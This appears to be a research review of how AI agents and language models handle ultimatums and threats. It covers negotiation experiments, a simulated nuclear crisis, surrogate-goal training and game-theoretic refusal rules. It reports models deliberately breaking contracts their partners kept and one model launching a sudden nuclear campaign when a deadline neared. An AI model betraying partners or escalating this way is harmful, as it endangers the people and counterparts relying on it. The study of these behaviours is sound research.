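| Market | Trained in isolation: matched | Average earnings | Trained with rivals: matched | Average earnings |
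|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 62% | $90 | 92% | $29 |
| Carriers scarce | 84% | $142 | 93% | $36 |
| Shippers scarce | 16% | $41 | 92% | $36 |

When only seven shippers were available, the network trained in isolation lost most of its matches to other carriers. It could agree on a price with a shipper and still lose the business, which had never happened in training. Its earnings fell by more than half but were still roughly equal to those of the network trained with rivals, because it earned about $255 on each match it won.

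Isolated training may not be the only reason carriers lost matches. The match rate of a carrier that used a hand-designed search method, with no training, fell from 69% to 23%, while two carriers that followed simple rules stayed at 89% or above. As de Avila-Armenta and colleagues note, a stable match rate does not show that training with rivals produced it. The carriers that lost their matches may have asked for too much when shippers had cheaper alternatives.

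Alternative offers give a counterpart much of the power of a commitment without binding it to anything. A shipper with a cheaper offer loses nothing by refusing the agent, so its refusal is credible and the agent can't rely on it to back down. An agent that has practiced with one counterpart at a time has no experience of this. If it has learned that the other side eventually concedes when it holds firm, it may mistake a counterpart with a real alternative for one that is bluffing.

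## How language models respond to threats and hard bargaining

Before a developer trains a language model to show restraint, the model already concedes in some situations and retaliates in others. Training with accommodating counterparts does not teach it how to respond to an ultimatum, so the model may fall back on these earlier tendencies. In experiments on general-purpose models, some made concessions that nobody had asked for, while others refused to concede anything even when they were losing a simulated nuclear crisis. The results differ partly because the experiments varied greatly in what a model lost by refusing to concede.

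### Conceding when nobody is pushing

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people play a trading game in groups of three, then gave the same starting positions to groups of language-model agents. Each player began with 10 chips of each color. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other color. If one player values a blue chip at $0.20 and gives it to a player who values it at $0.90 in return for a green chip, the first gains $0.30 and the second gains $0.40. Each player proposed three trades, which the others could accept or decline.

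The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024. In the three-color version, GPT-4o's groups captured 62% of the possible gains and the human groups 59%. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, while the models often offered more, sometimes five chips for one. Many of the models' proposals would have earned the proposer very little or left it worse off, and other models usually accepted. The best results, 74% to 80% of the possible gains, came from groups of a custom program that proposed only trades that benefited itself, even though these were often rejected.

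A group loses little from this kind of generosity, because another member receives whatever a player gives away. GPT-4o would lose more against a tougher player, but Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups, so each model met only partners as accommodating as itself. No player could threaten another or lock in an offer. The models made concessions without any pressure to do so, and the researchers suggest this may be because their training had rewarded smooth, cooperative conversation.

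A tendency to accommodate can also benefit whoever names a price first. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiate a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery and color. Randomly drawn weights set how important each term was to each side. In 123 negotiations over sedans, the final price closely followed the first price either side proposed, and was only weakly related to the weights on price. The researchers did not assign opening prices at random, so the first price may not have caused the final one. But the weak link to the weights makes it unlikely that opening prices simply reflected each side's priorities.

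A counterpart's opening price is not binding, but if a model's offers move toward it, the counterpart can get some of the benefit of a commitment without making one.

The sellers also conceded without getting much in return. When the two sides wanted different versions of a feature such as the interior or the warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who conceded on the car model or the interior ended up with almost the same price as sellers who did not. Telling the seller what the buyer wanted lowered the seller's average score from 0.45 to 0.40 and raised the buyer's from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is walking away and 1 is an ideal deal.

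Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to write down what they would demand in return for each concession before making an offer. When both sides knew each other's preferences, this requirement raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% without making the deals more efficient. Neither agent made threats or was designed to be stubborn, so the results are better evidence of how models trade concessions than of how they respond to a fixed demand.

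A simulated counterpart with known rules gives researchers more control. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language-model agents in 1,800 price negotiations each against simulated buyers and sellers. The strongest models closed nearly every possible deal but differed in how much of the gain they kept. One of the six kinds of counterpart bargained hard and used pressuring language, although its messages never affected its prices. Researchers could adapt the simulator to vary how often a counterpart bluffs about its final price.

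### Retaliating when it saves money

Models are much less forgiving once the other side has broken an agreement. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulated catering business, where the customer pays one week and the supplier buys ingredients and delivers dishes the next. Neither side can force the other to keep the contract, and the models' basic instructions were only to maximize their own results.

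To study how models carry out contracts separately from how they negotiate them, the researchers gave each model 180 ready-made contracts with programmed partners. One partner kept the contract until the model broke it, then stopped dealing with the model. Another never paid or delivered anything.

| Model | Broke the contract first, as supplier to a cooperative customer | Retaliated, as customer of a supplier that never delivered | Loss as supplier to a customer that never paid |
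|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | 89.5% | 19.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | 99.2% | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | 100% | 0 |

When playing the supplier, all three models eventually retaliated in every game, but Claude and Gemini first spent money on a customer that was not paying. Claude lost 19.6 on average, while a well-designed program with a cooperative customer earns about 49.

The models also broke contracts that their partners were keeping. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment after it had received all the goods. Like the Diplomacy agents that betrayed their partners late, it waited until the other side could no longer respond. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 93.6% of customers' breaches as deliberate, and making the contracts easier to fulfill did not reduce breaches. Telling the models not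 to break a contract first, or telling them they would deal with the same partner again, cut the breach rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. These instructions also lowered the models' earnings, so a company that deploys such a model has a reason to leave them out.

Nothing the model does can change the behavior of the program that never performs. But the program makes no demand, and the model gains nothing by going along with it. A customer saves money when it stops paying a supplier that never delivers, whereas an agent that refuses a locked-in demand for 80 of 100 units gives up the other 20. A supplier that stopped halfway through the contract and demanded a higher price to finish would be a closer test, because paying might then be better than walking away.

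When Sajja and colleagues had the same models negotiate contracts with one another, the models were much less guarded. They agreed in 159 of 162 negotiations, and about 15% of the contracts failed to leave both sides better off than no deal. The worst results came in settings where prices and delivery losses were highly unpredictable, so the models probably misjudged what the contracts were worth rather than gave in to pressure.

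### Refusing to concede in a nuclear crisis

The models resisted most strongly when the other side used threats. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

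Eight of the actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. After one side took a nuclear-level action, including threats as well as strikes, the other side de-escalated to a less aggressive action only 25% of the time. After actions at the level of tactical nuclear strikes, this fell to 18%.

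GPT-5.2's behavior is the most relevant to restraint about commitments. In games without a deadline, it signaled caution and acted cautiously, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. In one of these games, against a copy of itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signaling in 40 turns, although one was slowly losing territory. With a deadline, it became far more aggressive. The table shows wins in games between different models.

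| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's median peak escalation rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, on the simulation's scale where nuclear strikes begin at 450 and all-out war is 1,000. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then ordered a broad nuclear campaign on the last turn. The simulation sometimes replaced an action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and here it turned the campaign into all-out war, which GPT-5.2 never chose itself.

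This resembles a collapse of restraint. The model was cautious with a cautious partner, lost to aggressive ones, and abandoned its caution when staying cautious meant certain defeat. Payne suspects that training on human feedback had made the model reluctant to escalate without ruling escalation out, but an outsider cannot confirm this. Nobody had trained it specifically to avoid making binding commitments. The games with deadlines used different crises from those without, so the deadline may not be the only cause. Four games are also a small sample for judging a model.

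The opponents made threats but could change course every turn, whatever they had announced. The scoring also favored escalation, because territory that one side gave up went to the other, and the game ended in mutual destruction only if both chose all-out war in the same turn. In Chicken, a driver who knows that the other cannot swerve does better by yielding. The leaders in this game never knew that an opponent could not back down, and yielding brought them closer to defeat.

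### Redirecting a threat

None of these experiments was designed to change how a model responds to threats. The closest attempt is *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026). A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an owner gives an agent so that others will threaten something the owner does not care about. Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which change how agents bargain without leaving anyone worse off.

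In their example, Alice wants Bob to leave a local market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Bob tells his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about Alice spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which is just as likely to get her way and costs her the same if she carries it out. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

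Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $300, the advertisements would cost him $500, the agent gives in 60% of the time, and Alice always carries out a threat that fails.

| | Alice threatens to run advertisements | Alice threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in (60%) | Bob loses $300 | Bob loses $300 |
| Agent refuses (40%) | Bob loses $500, Alice loses $100 | Bob loses nothing, Alice loses $100 |
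| Bob's average loss | $380 | $180 |

Bob gains $200 on average, although his agent is as firm as before. The scheme only works if Alice believes that the agent treats the two threats alike. If it refused more often when she threatened to burn money, she would go back to threatening him with the advertisements, and if it gave in more often, Bob would make unnecessary concessions. The agent therefore has to respond to the money-burning threat just as it would have responded to the advertisement threat, which takes more precision than being firm.

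An agent with a surrogate goal still needs a policy for when to refuse threats. If it gives in to every ordinary threat, it would also give in to every threat to burn money. This surrogate goal also would not help against a locked-in demand for 80 of 100 units, because an agent that refuses loses only the deal, so there is no separate punishment to redirect. The experiment is useful here because it shows how precisely developers can instill a narrow response to threats and what else changes when they do.

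### Writing the threats

Oesterheld and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios ranging from burglary to trade wars, then checked and corrected them in two rounds of human review. Each scenario has three versions, with an ordinary, a surrogate or a pointless threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumors if the owner refuses. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much of its own money as the rumors would have cost the owner. In the pointless version, it threatens something that neither side cares about, such as spending money on pineapple pizzas and throwing them away. The pointless threats help detect an agent that has merely learned to take any strange threat seriously.

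GPT-4 also produced variants in which the threatener was subtle, blunt, aggressive or calm. Early drafts tended to describe the tone, so the researchers had GPT-4 write the threatener's words and include them in the story. In other variants, the threatener argued that burning money was a serious matter. The reported results do not use any of these variants, so they don't show whether a trained response would persist if the tone changed.

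In early tests, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Even strong models often gave in to empty threats as much as to real ones, perhaps because people in their training text seldom make threats that have no force. The researchers therefore wrote a long prompt telling the models to weigh costs and benefits, always give in to highly effective threats and never give in to empty ones. The concession rates in the experiment partly reflect those instructions, so they are poor evidence of how often a model gives in without such a prompt.

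### Four ways to instill the response

The simplest method used a single prompt with an explanation of surrogate goals and a request to adopt one. The second split the task into three steps, each in a separate conversation. The model first checked whether someone was threatening to burn their own money. If so, it rewrote the scenario with an ordinary threat of the same cost. It then responded to the rewritten scenario without access to the original or any mention of surrogate goals. In the ScamCo case, the last step would present a threat such as spreading rumors, and the model would respond as it normally does.

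If a model has information showing that a threat is harmless to its owner, it has a good reason to refuse to give in. Similarly, a model trained in restraint could reason that it should abandon it when an ultimatum makes restraint disadvantageous.

A third method kept the three steps but fine-tuned the model to do the rewriting. The fourth fine-tuned the model's responses directly. One version of it trained GPT-3.5 to respond to threats to burn money with the answers it had given to matching ordinary threats. The training answers discussed rumors when the threat was about banknotes, yet this method worked well, and better than training GPT-3.5 on answers from GPT-4, a stronger model. The researchers trained each fine-tuned version on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32.

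### Measuring a change in how often a model gives in

A model may give in to the same threat on one occasion and refuse it on another, so Oesterheld and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each threat. If x̄ is the share of answers that gave in to the ordinary threat before any change, and ȳ is the share that gave in to the surrogate threat afterward, they estimated the squared difference between the underlying probabilities as

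(x̄ − ȳ)² − sₓ²/n − sᵧ²/n

where n is the number of answers and s² is the variance of each set of answers. The last two terms remove the difference that chance alone would produce. If a model gives in to both threats exactly a quarter of the time, two samples of 20 will still have an average squared difference of about 0.019. A real gap of 10 percentage points adds only 0.01, so without the correction, noise could easily hide it.

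A researcher could use the same measurement to test commitment restraint. They could present each ultimatum many times before and after the training, and check whether learning not to commit first also changed how often the agent gives in.

Fine-tuning reproduced the original response most closely, the three-step method came a close second, and the single prompt did much worse. The three-step results for GPT-3.5 are weak evidence because the model refused to rewrite many scenarios, leaving results for only 55 of the 101. The other models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. All of them are now old, and newer models may follow a single prompt more reliably.

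### What else changed

To check whether each method also changed behavior that should have stayed the same, the researchers added 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody makes a threat, such as a fire in a building where someone keeps cash. The figures in the table are rough averages in percentage points.

| | Single prompt | Three steps | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to ordinary threats | Changed noticeably | Little or no change | Little or no change |
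| Giving in to pointless threats | Varied by model | Little or no increase | Little or no increase |
| Choices about burning money without a threat | Shifted by just over 5 points, or over 10 without written reasoning | Shifted by 1 to 5 points | Shifted by about 9 points |
| Scores on tests of knowledge, math and coding | Fell for some models | Little or no change | Little or no change |

With the single prompt, Claude 3 Opus's test scores fell substantially, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores did not drop much. The three-step method had the fewest side effects because it intervenes only when the first step detects the relevant kind of threat.

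The fine-tuned model changed least where its training had covered the behavior. Its responses to ordinary and pointless threats, which were in its training examples, stayed about the same. Its choices shifted by about 9 points when there was a fire but no threat, a case the examples did not include. The prompt may account for some of this shift, since the fine-tuned models in this comparison also received it. Still, the pattern suggests that training an agent not to lock in demands could make it hesitate over useful commitments, such as signing a contract or quoting a fixed price, unless the training includes examples of those too.

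### Threats unlike those in training

The fine-tuned response carried over to scenarios the model had not seen. But GPT-4 had written both the training and test scenarios from the same instructions, with the same three versions and the same choice between giving in and refusing. As with the unfamiliar cooks in the kitchen experiments, the test threats were new but of the same kind as those in training.

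One version of the experiment deliberately used different kinds of threats in training and testing. The model learned only from scenarios in which carrying out the ordinary threat would be immoral, for example by spreading lies or hurting someone, and then faced scenarios in which the threat would do only economic harm. Oesterheld and colleagues draw no separate conclusion about how well the response transferred, so the experiment does not settle whether it holds for threats unlike those in training. The change was also modest, because the threats were still presented as short written stories that called for one decision.

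The threatener in these stories does not react. Some scenarios make the threat more credible, for instance by mentioning that the threatener has a history of following through, but a reputation is weaker than a lock-in the other side can verify. The agent cannot test the threat by refusing once, as it could with a counterpart it meets repeatedly, and the threatener cannot adapt to what the agent has learned. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that real cases would be harder to specify. For example, if Bob's agent could answer the advertisements with its own campaign, it is unclear what the matching response to burning money would be.

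The success of the three-step method suggests that developers could also build restraint by adding a separate step that recognizes ultimatums and passes them to a procedure designed for them, without changing the rest of the agent's behavior. This would depend on recognizing the ultimatum, which is easy when a character in a short story threatens to burn banknotes but harder when a counterpart keeps repeating a demand.

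## Ways to refuse an ultimatum without committing first

An agent that recognizes an ultimatum still needs a rule for answering it. Accepting every ultimatum rewards counterparts for committing first, but refusing every one loses all deals with counterparts that really can't back down. Researchers have proposed several rules between these extremes. Some remove the counterpart's gain from an unfair demand, while others accept that clashes will happen and try to reduce the harm they cause. The support for these rules is almost entirely mathematical.

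### Accepting an unfair demand some of the time

The idea behind the best-known rule comes from *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013). Two agents that can read each other's code play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over the four rounds, each agent gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. Suppose the counterpart will only agree to a deal in which it defects once and the agent always cooperates, which gives the counterpart 14 and the agent 9. The agent would get 1 point more by accepting than it would from constant mutual defection, but any counterpart that could predict its acceptance would then offer it nothing better.

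Yudkowsky proposes accepting an unfair deal only if the counterpart also does worse than it would under a fair one. Say the agent thinks 12 each is fair, while the counterpart sincerely thinks the agent should get 11 and itself 13. They could settle on 10 for the agent and 11 for the counterpart. Both still do better than 8, and neither gains from a self-serving idea of fairness.

In the discussion under the post, Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful version in which each side gets what the other thinks it deserves, here 11 and 12. Another commenter objected that the counterpart would then get 12 whatever it claimed, so it could claim at no loss that the agent deserved only 9. A small penalty for skewed claims solves this but creates some waste. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) later formalized Yudkowsky's idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it does not consider itself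 exploited.

These settlements require a range of possible deals, and a committed counterpart offers only one. Yudkowsky later adapted the idea to ultimatums by using chance. The agent accepts an unfair demand just rarely enough that the counterpart gains nothing by making it. If an even split of 100 units is fair, the agent accepts a demand for D units with a probability of at most

p = 50 / D

If the counterpart demands 80, p is 0.625. The counterpart then averages 0.625 × 80 = 50 units, the same as it would get from an even split, and the agent averages 0.625 × 20 = 12.5. The agent should accept slightly less often than this, so that the counterpart does strictly better by splitting evenly.

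| Locked-in demand | Highest chance of accepting | Counterpart's average | Agent's average | Average loss to both sides together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83% | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 70 | 71% | 50 | 21.4 | 28.6 |
| 80 | 62.5% | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 56% | 50 | 5.6 | 44.4 |
| 99 | 51% | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |

The agent doesn't have to find out whether the counterpart is greedy or just has a different idea of fairness, because it responds the same way to both. If the counterpart sincerely believes it deserves 60, they still reach a deal five times in six, whereas the two AIs in Kokotajlo's example, whose standards of fairness differ, never reach one.

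The rule also works in games where a clash does active harm. If W is the counterpart's payoff when the agent gives way, C its payoff from a clash, and F its payoff from the fair outcome, the agent can give way with a probability of up to (F − C) / (W − C). In the version of Chicken with payoffs of 1 for winning, −10 for a crash and 0 if both swerve, this is 10/11, or about 91%. The remaining chance of a crash, about 9%, cancels the counterpart's gain from going straight. Against a counterpart that goes straight, the agent averages −1.8, compared with −1 if it always swerves and −10 if it never does.

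But the agent needs to know the counterpart's payoffs to calculate this. If winning were secretly worth 5 to the counterpart instead of 1, the counterpart would average 3.6 by going straight against this agent and 0 by cooperating, so the rule would not deter it.

### When the rule pays

Once a counterpart has really locked in a demand for 80, the agent loses 7.5 units on average by following the rule instead of accepting. It recovers this loss only if other counterparts treat it more fairly as a result. The table compares three policies, assuming that a fixed counterpart demands 80 from everyone and a selective one demands it only when it expects to gain.

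| Policy | Average against a fixed counterpart | Average against a selective counterpart | Beats always accepting if the selective share is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 20 | 20 | – |
| Accept slightly less than 62.5% of the time | About 12.5 | 50 | 20% |
| Always refuse | 0 | 50 | 40% |

Deciding by chance whether to refuse therefore halves the share of counterparts that must be selective for refusal to be worthwhile. But training that scores each encounter separately would still push the agent's chance of accepting toward 100%.

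A selective counterpart also has to know about the rule before it makes its demand. It could read the agent's code or instructions, but it could learn little from a short record of past deals. An agent that accepts 62.5% of demands will accept three in a row about a quarter of the time, and so look as if it always gives in. It will accept ten in a row less than 1% of the time. An experimenter who tested the agent with a single ultimatum would have the same difficulty, because the agent would usually accept.

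A counterpart may also bluff by demanding 80 when it would settle for an even split if the agent refused. Against an agent that accepts 62.5% of the time, the bluffer averages 0.625 × 80 + 0.375 × 50 = 68.75 units, more than the 50 it would get by being fair. The rule deters bluffing only if a refusal is final, which means the agent must turn down the even split as well.

An agent that can verify lock-ins could refuse every unverified demand for 80, while remaining open to an even split, and accept verified demands slightly less than 62.5% of the time. A bluffer would then get 50 and a committed counterpart would average slightly less, so neither would gain by demanding 80. The drawback is that when a counterpart is locked in but can't prove it, neither side gets a deal.

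Outside opportunities can also make the rule fail. Yudkowsky points out that offering a buyer half as many paperclips at a lower price doesn't penalize the buyer if they can get the same offer from another seller and end up with as many paperclips for less money.

### Whether a policy of refusal is itself a commitment

When an agent's random draw comes up "refuse", accepting would still give it 20 units and refusing would give it nothing. If it can reconsider, it will be tempted to accept, and counterparts that foresee this have no reason to fear a refusal. If it can't reconsider, it has made a commitment of its own, which is the main objection to the rule.

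Defenders can reply that an agent following this rule responds the same way to early and late demands, so a counterpart gains nothing by locking in early and neither side has a reason to hurry. Unlike a flat demand for 80, the policy also depends on what the counterpart does, and the agent claims no more than an even split. Two agents that follow the policy and agree on what is fair never clash. Like the Diplomacy agents' punishment of broken contracts, the policy is compatible with commitment restraint if the agent or its developers thought it through first.

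This answers the charge of hypocrisy, but counterparts might still do the same thing with a less modest standard. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) uses "Fair Policy" to mean making a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. DiGiovanni argues that even if agents that want a fair deal can agree on what fairness means, the policy solves the problem only if virtually every agent capable of high-stakes bargaining adopts it, or if counterparts choose their own policies in response to the agent's.

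DiGiovanni doubts both assumptions. The first may fail because agents may have to make important commitments before they are very capable, and even capable agents may reason differently if they have dealt with different counterparts, a problem similar to partner overfitting. The second may fail because the counterpart can reason as the agent does. The agent refuses to let its policy depend on the counterpart's, since that would invite exploitation. The counterpart can likewise ignore the agent's policy, decide that most agents will yield to an unconditional demand, and make one.

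If that happens, both the agent and the counterpart lose, though the agent has not been exploited, because the counterpart did no better than it would have with a fair offer. DiGiovanni does not expect such demands to be the norm, since more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. But DiGiovanni argues that nobody should be confident such demands will be rare enough when a clash could be catastrophic.

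In the division game, refusing some of the time does better on average than accepting every demand if just over a fifth of counterparts respond to the agent's policy, so DiGiovanni's doubts don't justify always accepting. They are a stronger reason not to rely on the rule alone where refusal could lead to a war. A developer can tolerate losing a sale in three out of eight encounters with a stubborn supplier, but not a disaster anywhere near that often.

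Yudkowsky's original procedure, in which both sides move down a list of increasingly wasteful compromises until they meet, has a different weakness. DiGiovanni imagines an aligned AI called Friendly and a misaligned one called Clippy, which is confident that Friendly will back down and does not much mind a fight. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly will know they will avoid the worst outcome and may demand more than it otherwise would, so Clippy refuses. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but the promise would be credible only if Friendly proved how it would have behaved had Clippy refused.

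### Counterparts that pretend to be stubborn

These arguments mostly assume that each side can verify what the other has committed to. Economists have studied the opposite case, in which a responder knows only that a few counterparts are truly unable to compromise. *Reputational Bargaining*, a survey by Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), traces this work to a result Roger Myerson published in 1991. In Myerson's model, two players take turns making offers, and there is a small chance that one of them is obstinate, meaning that it always demands a fixed share and never accepts less. If both players are patient, the possibly obstinate player gets close to that share even when it is not obstinate.

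Each time a counterpart refuses to compromise, it becomes more likely that the counterpart is truly obstinate. Suppose 1% of counterparts are truly obstinate and the rest give up half the time in each round. After ten rounds without a concession, the chance that the counterpart is obstinate rises from 1% to about 91%. A responder that can foresee that it will eventually be persuaded of the counterpart's obstinacy has little reason to wait, so it gives in near the start. An ordinary counterpart that knows this can profit by imitating an obstinate one.

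In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) allowed both sides to be obstinate. The players make incompatible demands, and each then decides how long to hold out before accepting the other's terms. Delay makes any deal worth less to both. If they discount the future at the same rate r, a player that isn't obstinate gives in at the rate that makes the other side just willing to keep waiting.

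rate of giving in = r × (1 − own demand) / (sum of the two demands − 1)

Strictly, this is the rate as the other side sees it, since that side cannot tell whether the player is obstinate. Suppose a counterpart demands 80 of 100 units and an agent demands 50, each has a 1% chance of being obstinate, and each side loses 5% a week to delay.

| | Agent demanding 50 | Counterpart demanding 80 |
|---|---|---|
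| What the other side could accept now | 50 | 20 |
| Weekly rate of giving in | 0.05 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 8.3% | 0.05 × 0.2 / 0.3 = 3.3% |
| Time until the other side is sure it is obstinate, if neither gives in at the start | 55 weeks | 138 weeks |

The more moderate player convinces the other side sooner that it will never give in. The counterpart puts off a deal worth 50 by waiting, so it will wait only if the agent seems quite likely to give in soon. Each week the agent holds out is therefore strong evidence that it will never give in. The agent puts off a deal worth only 20 by waiting, so each week the counterpart holds out is weaker evidence about the counterpart.

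In equilibrium, both players must become certain at the same moment, and the slower one makes up the difference by sometimes conceding immediately. Here the counterpart is slower, and it accepts the even split at the outset about 94% of the time. The agent averages about 48 units, more than twice what it would get by accepting the demand for 80.

This result depends on the counterpart being unable to rule out that the agent is obstinate, though a 1% chance is enough. If the counterpart knew that the agent would always adapt, Myerson's result would apply and the agent would get about 20. A developer who trains an agent never to be obstinate, and lets others verify this, could therefore give away most of the agent's bargaining power.

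Each player's share also depends on its patience. Abreu and Gul show that as obstinate types become very rare, delay disappears and the players' shares become inversely proportional to their discount rates, provided that there are enough varieties of obstinate types. An agent whose discount rate is three times its counterpart's would get about a quarter of the surplus.

The players also need accurate beliefs about each other to reach this equilibrium, which is a lot to expect of two AI systems unfamiliar with each other. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a version that assumes much less about what each player believes. In it, a player with a 1% chance of becoming committed can guarantee itself only about 18 units against an uncommitted opponent. To guarantee that much, it must open by demanding about 18 units and then raise its demand just enough to compensate for delay.

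If the agent can get 25 units elsewhere, it will walk away once it is convinced that the counterpart will never offer more than 20, so a counterpart that isn't obstinate gains nothing by pretending to be. Compte and Jehiel proved in 2002 that if both sides have such an alternative, they settle immediately on the terms they would have reached without any obstinate types. Their result matters most when the obstinate types are few and greedy, because the agent may still prefer accepting a moderate demand to leaving.

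Courts and arbitrators change what a responder can infer from an ultimatum. In Ekmekci and Zhang's *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities*, a party with a justified claim threatens to go to court whenever it can, and a party with a weak claim sometimes makes the same threat as a bluff. The responder therefore can't treat the threat alone as proof of a strong case.

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015) tested Abreu and Gul's theory in a laboratory. Players first made demands at the same time, then decided when, if ever, to give in. Some faced another person and others faced a computer that never changed its demand, without knowing which. As the theory predicts, they made the same demands as the computer more often than did a control group whose members always faced another person. Some instead opened by asking only for what an obstinate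 opponent would leave them.

Many players still demanded an even split, and agreements took longer than predicted. In a later experiment that Fanning and Wolitzky describe, researchers gave players the option of leaving. Players imitated the greedy computer less, but they left too often, so the results were no more efficient overall.

The study's participants were people, and the computer's demand was fixed before the game, so the study shows that ordinary bargainers will copy a committed opponent when they can be mistaken for one. The same could happen with AI agents, perhaps more easily, since an agent can run many copies that repeat a demand without embarrassment. An agent that has practiced only with accommodating partners has never had to tell a truly committed opponent from an imitator.

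### Revising a policy after a surprise

Decision theorists have a more general way to justify refusing at a loss. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have been best to adopt before it learned what its counterpart had done. It can refuse a locked-in demand because a policy of refusing would have discouraged the demand, even though refusing now leaves it worse off. But the agent may have chosen its policy without imagining some kinds of counterpart. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask what the agent should do when it meets a counterpart it hadn't imagined.

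In their version of Chicken, a driver called Alice faces a predictor that moves first and knows exactly how she will respond to each of its moves. Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. If Alice's policy is to go straight even after seeing the predictor go straight, the predictor foresees a crash and swerves. If her policy is to swerve in that situation, the predictor goes straight.

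The predictor might instead be "crazy", with probability c, and go straight whatever Alice does. Always going straight then earns Alice −10c on average, while swerving whenever the predictor goes straight earns her −1. Always going straight is therefore better if c is below 10%. It averages −0.5 when c is 5% and −2 when c is 20%.

Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She expects every predictor to swerve, so she plans to always go straight. Then she sees a predictor go straight. If she is closed-minded, she keeps to her plan and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start. She swerves if the answer is 20%, but still goes straight if it is 5%.

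Open-minded Alice revises her view of what kinds of counterpart exist in general, but she does not let this counterpart's move determine how firm she should have been. An ordinary learner would simply update on what it had seen, conclude that a predictor willing to go straight against a firm driver must be crazy, and always swerve.

A normal predictor can still exploit Alice by going straight if it foresees that the surprise will make her revise her policy and swerve. She could prevent this by refusing any revision that would make her exploitable, but she would then crash into every truly crazy predictor. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always avoid both problems. They prefer the open-minded version that is best given Alice's revised beliefs, although it is sometimes exploitable.

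An agent with commitment restraint may be in a similar position when it first meets a committed counterpart, because it formed its habits without encountering any. The comparison is loose, since a neural network need not have explicit beliefs about types of counterpart, and no real counterpart predicts perfectly. But it is another reason to vary the share of truly immovable counterparts in a test and see whether the agent's willingness to yield changes.

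Updatelessness can't prevent every clash either. DiGiovanni points out that two updateless agents that ignore each other's demands are playing an ordinary game of Chicken. They can still crash even if they formed their expectations of each other carefully.

### Making a clash less costly

No rule guarantees agreement, so another approach is to reduce the damage when bargaining fails. A safe Pareto improvement changes how the agents bargain so that all of them end up at least as well off as they would have been, whatever strategies they started with. One example is a surrogate goal, which redirects threats toward something the target's owner does not care about. Another is renegotiation, in which the agents keep their demands but agree in advance on a less destructive outcome if bargaining fails.

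The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda gives an example in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. With renegotiation, each keeps its demand but adds that if the demands clash and the other AI has a similar clause, it will accept a struggle for control without the device. They still fail to agree, and one may still lose everything, but they avoid the worst result without either having to accept the other's idea of fairness.

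Such a clause can backfire if it makes a clash so mild that the other side demands more. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni and colleagues, sets a limit that avoids this, and *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) explains the result. Each agent offers a fallback that is no better for its counterpart than the counterpart's worst efficient deal. A deal is efficient if neither side can do better without hurting the other. In bargaining over a divisible prize, the counterpart's worst efficient deal is to concede everything. The counterpart then has no reason to prefer a clash to an agreement.

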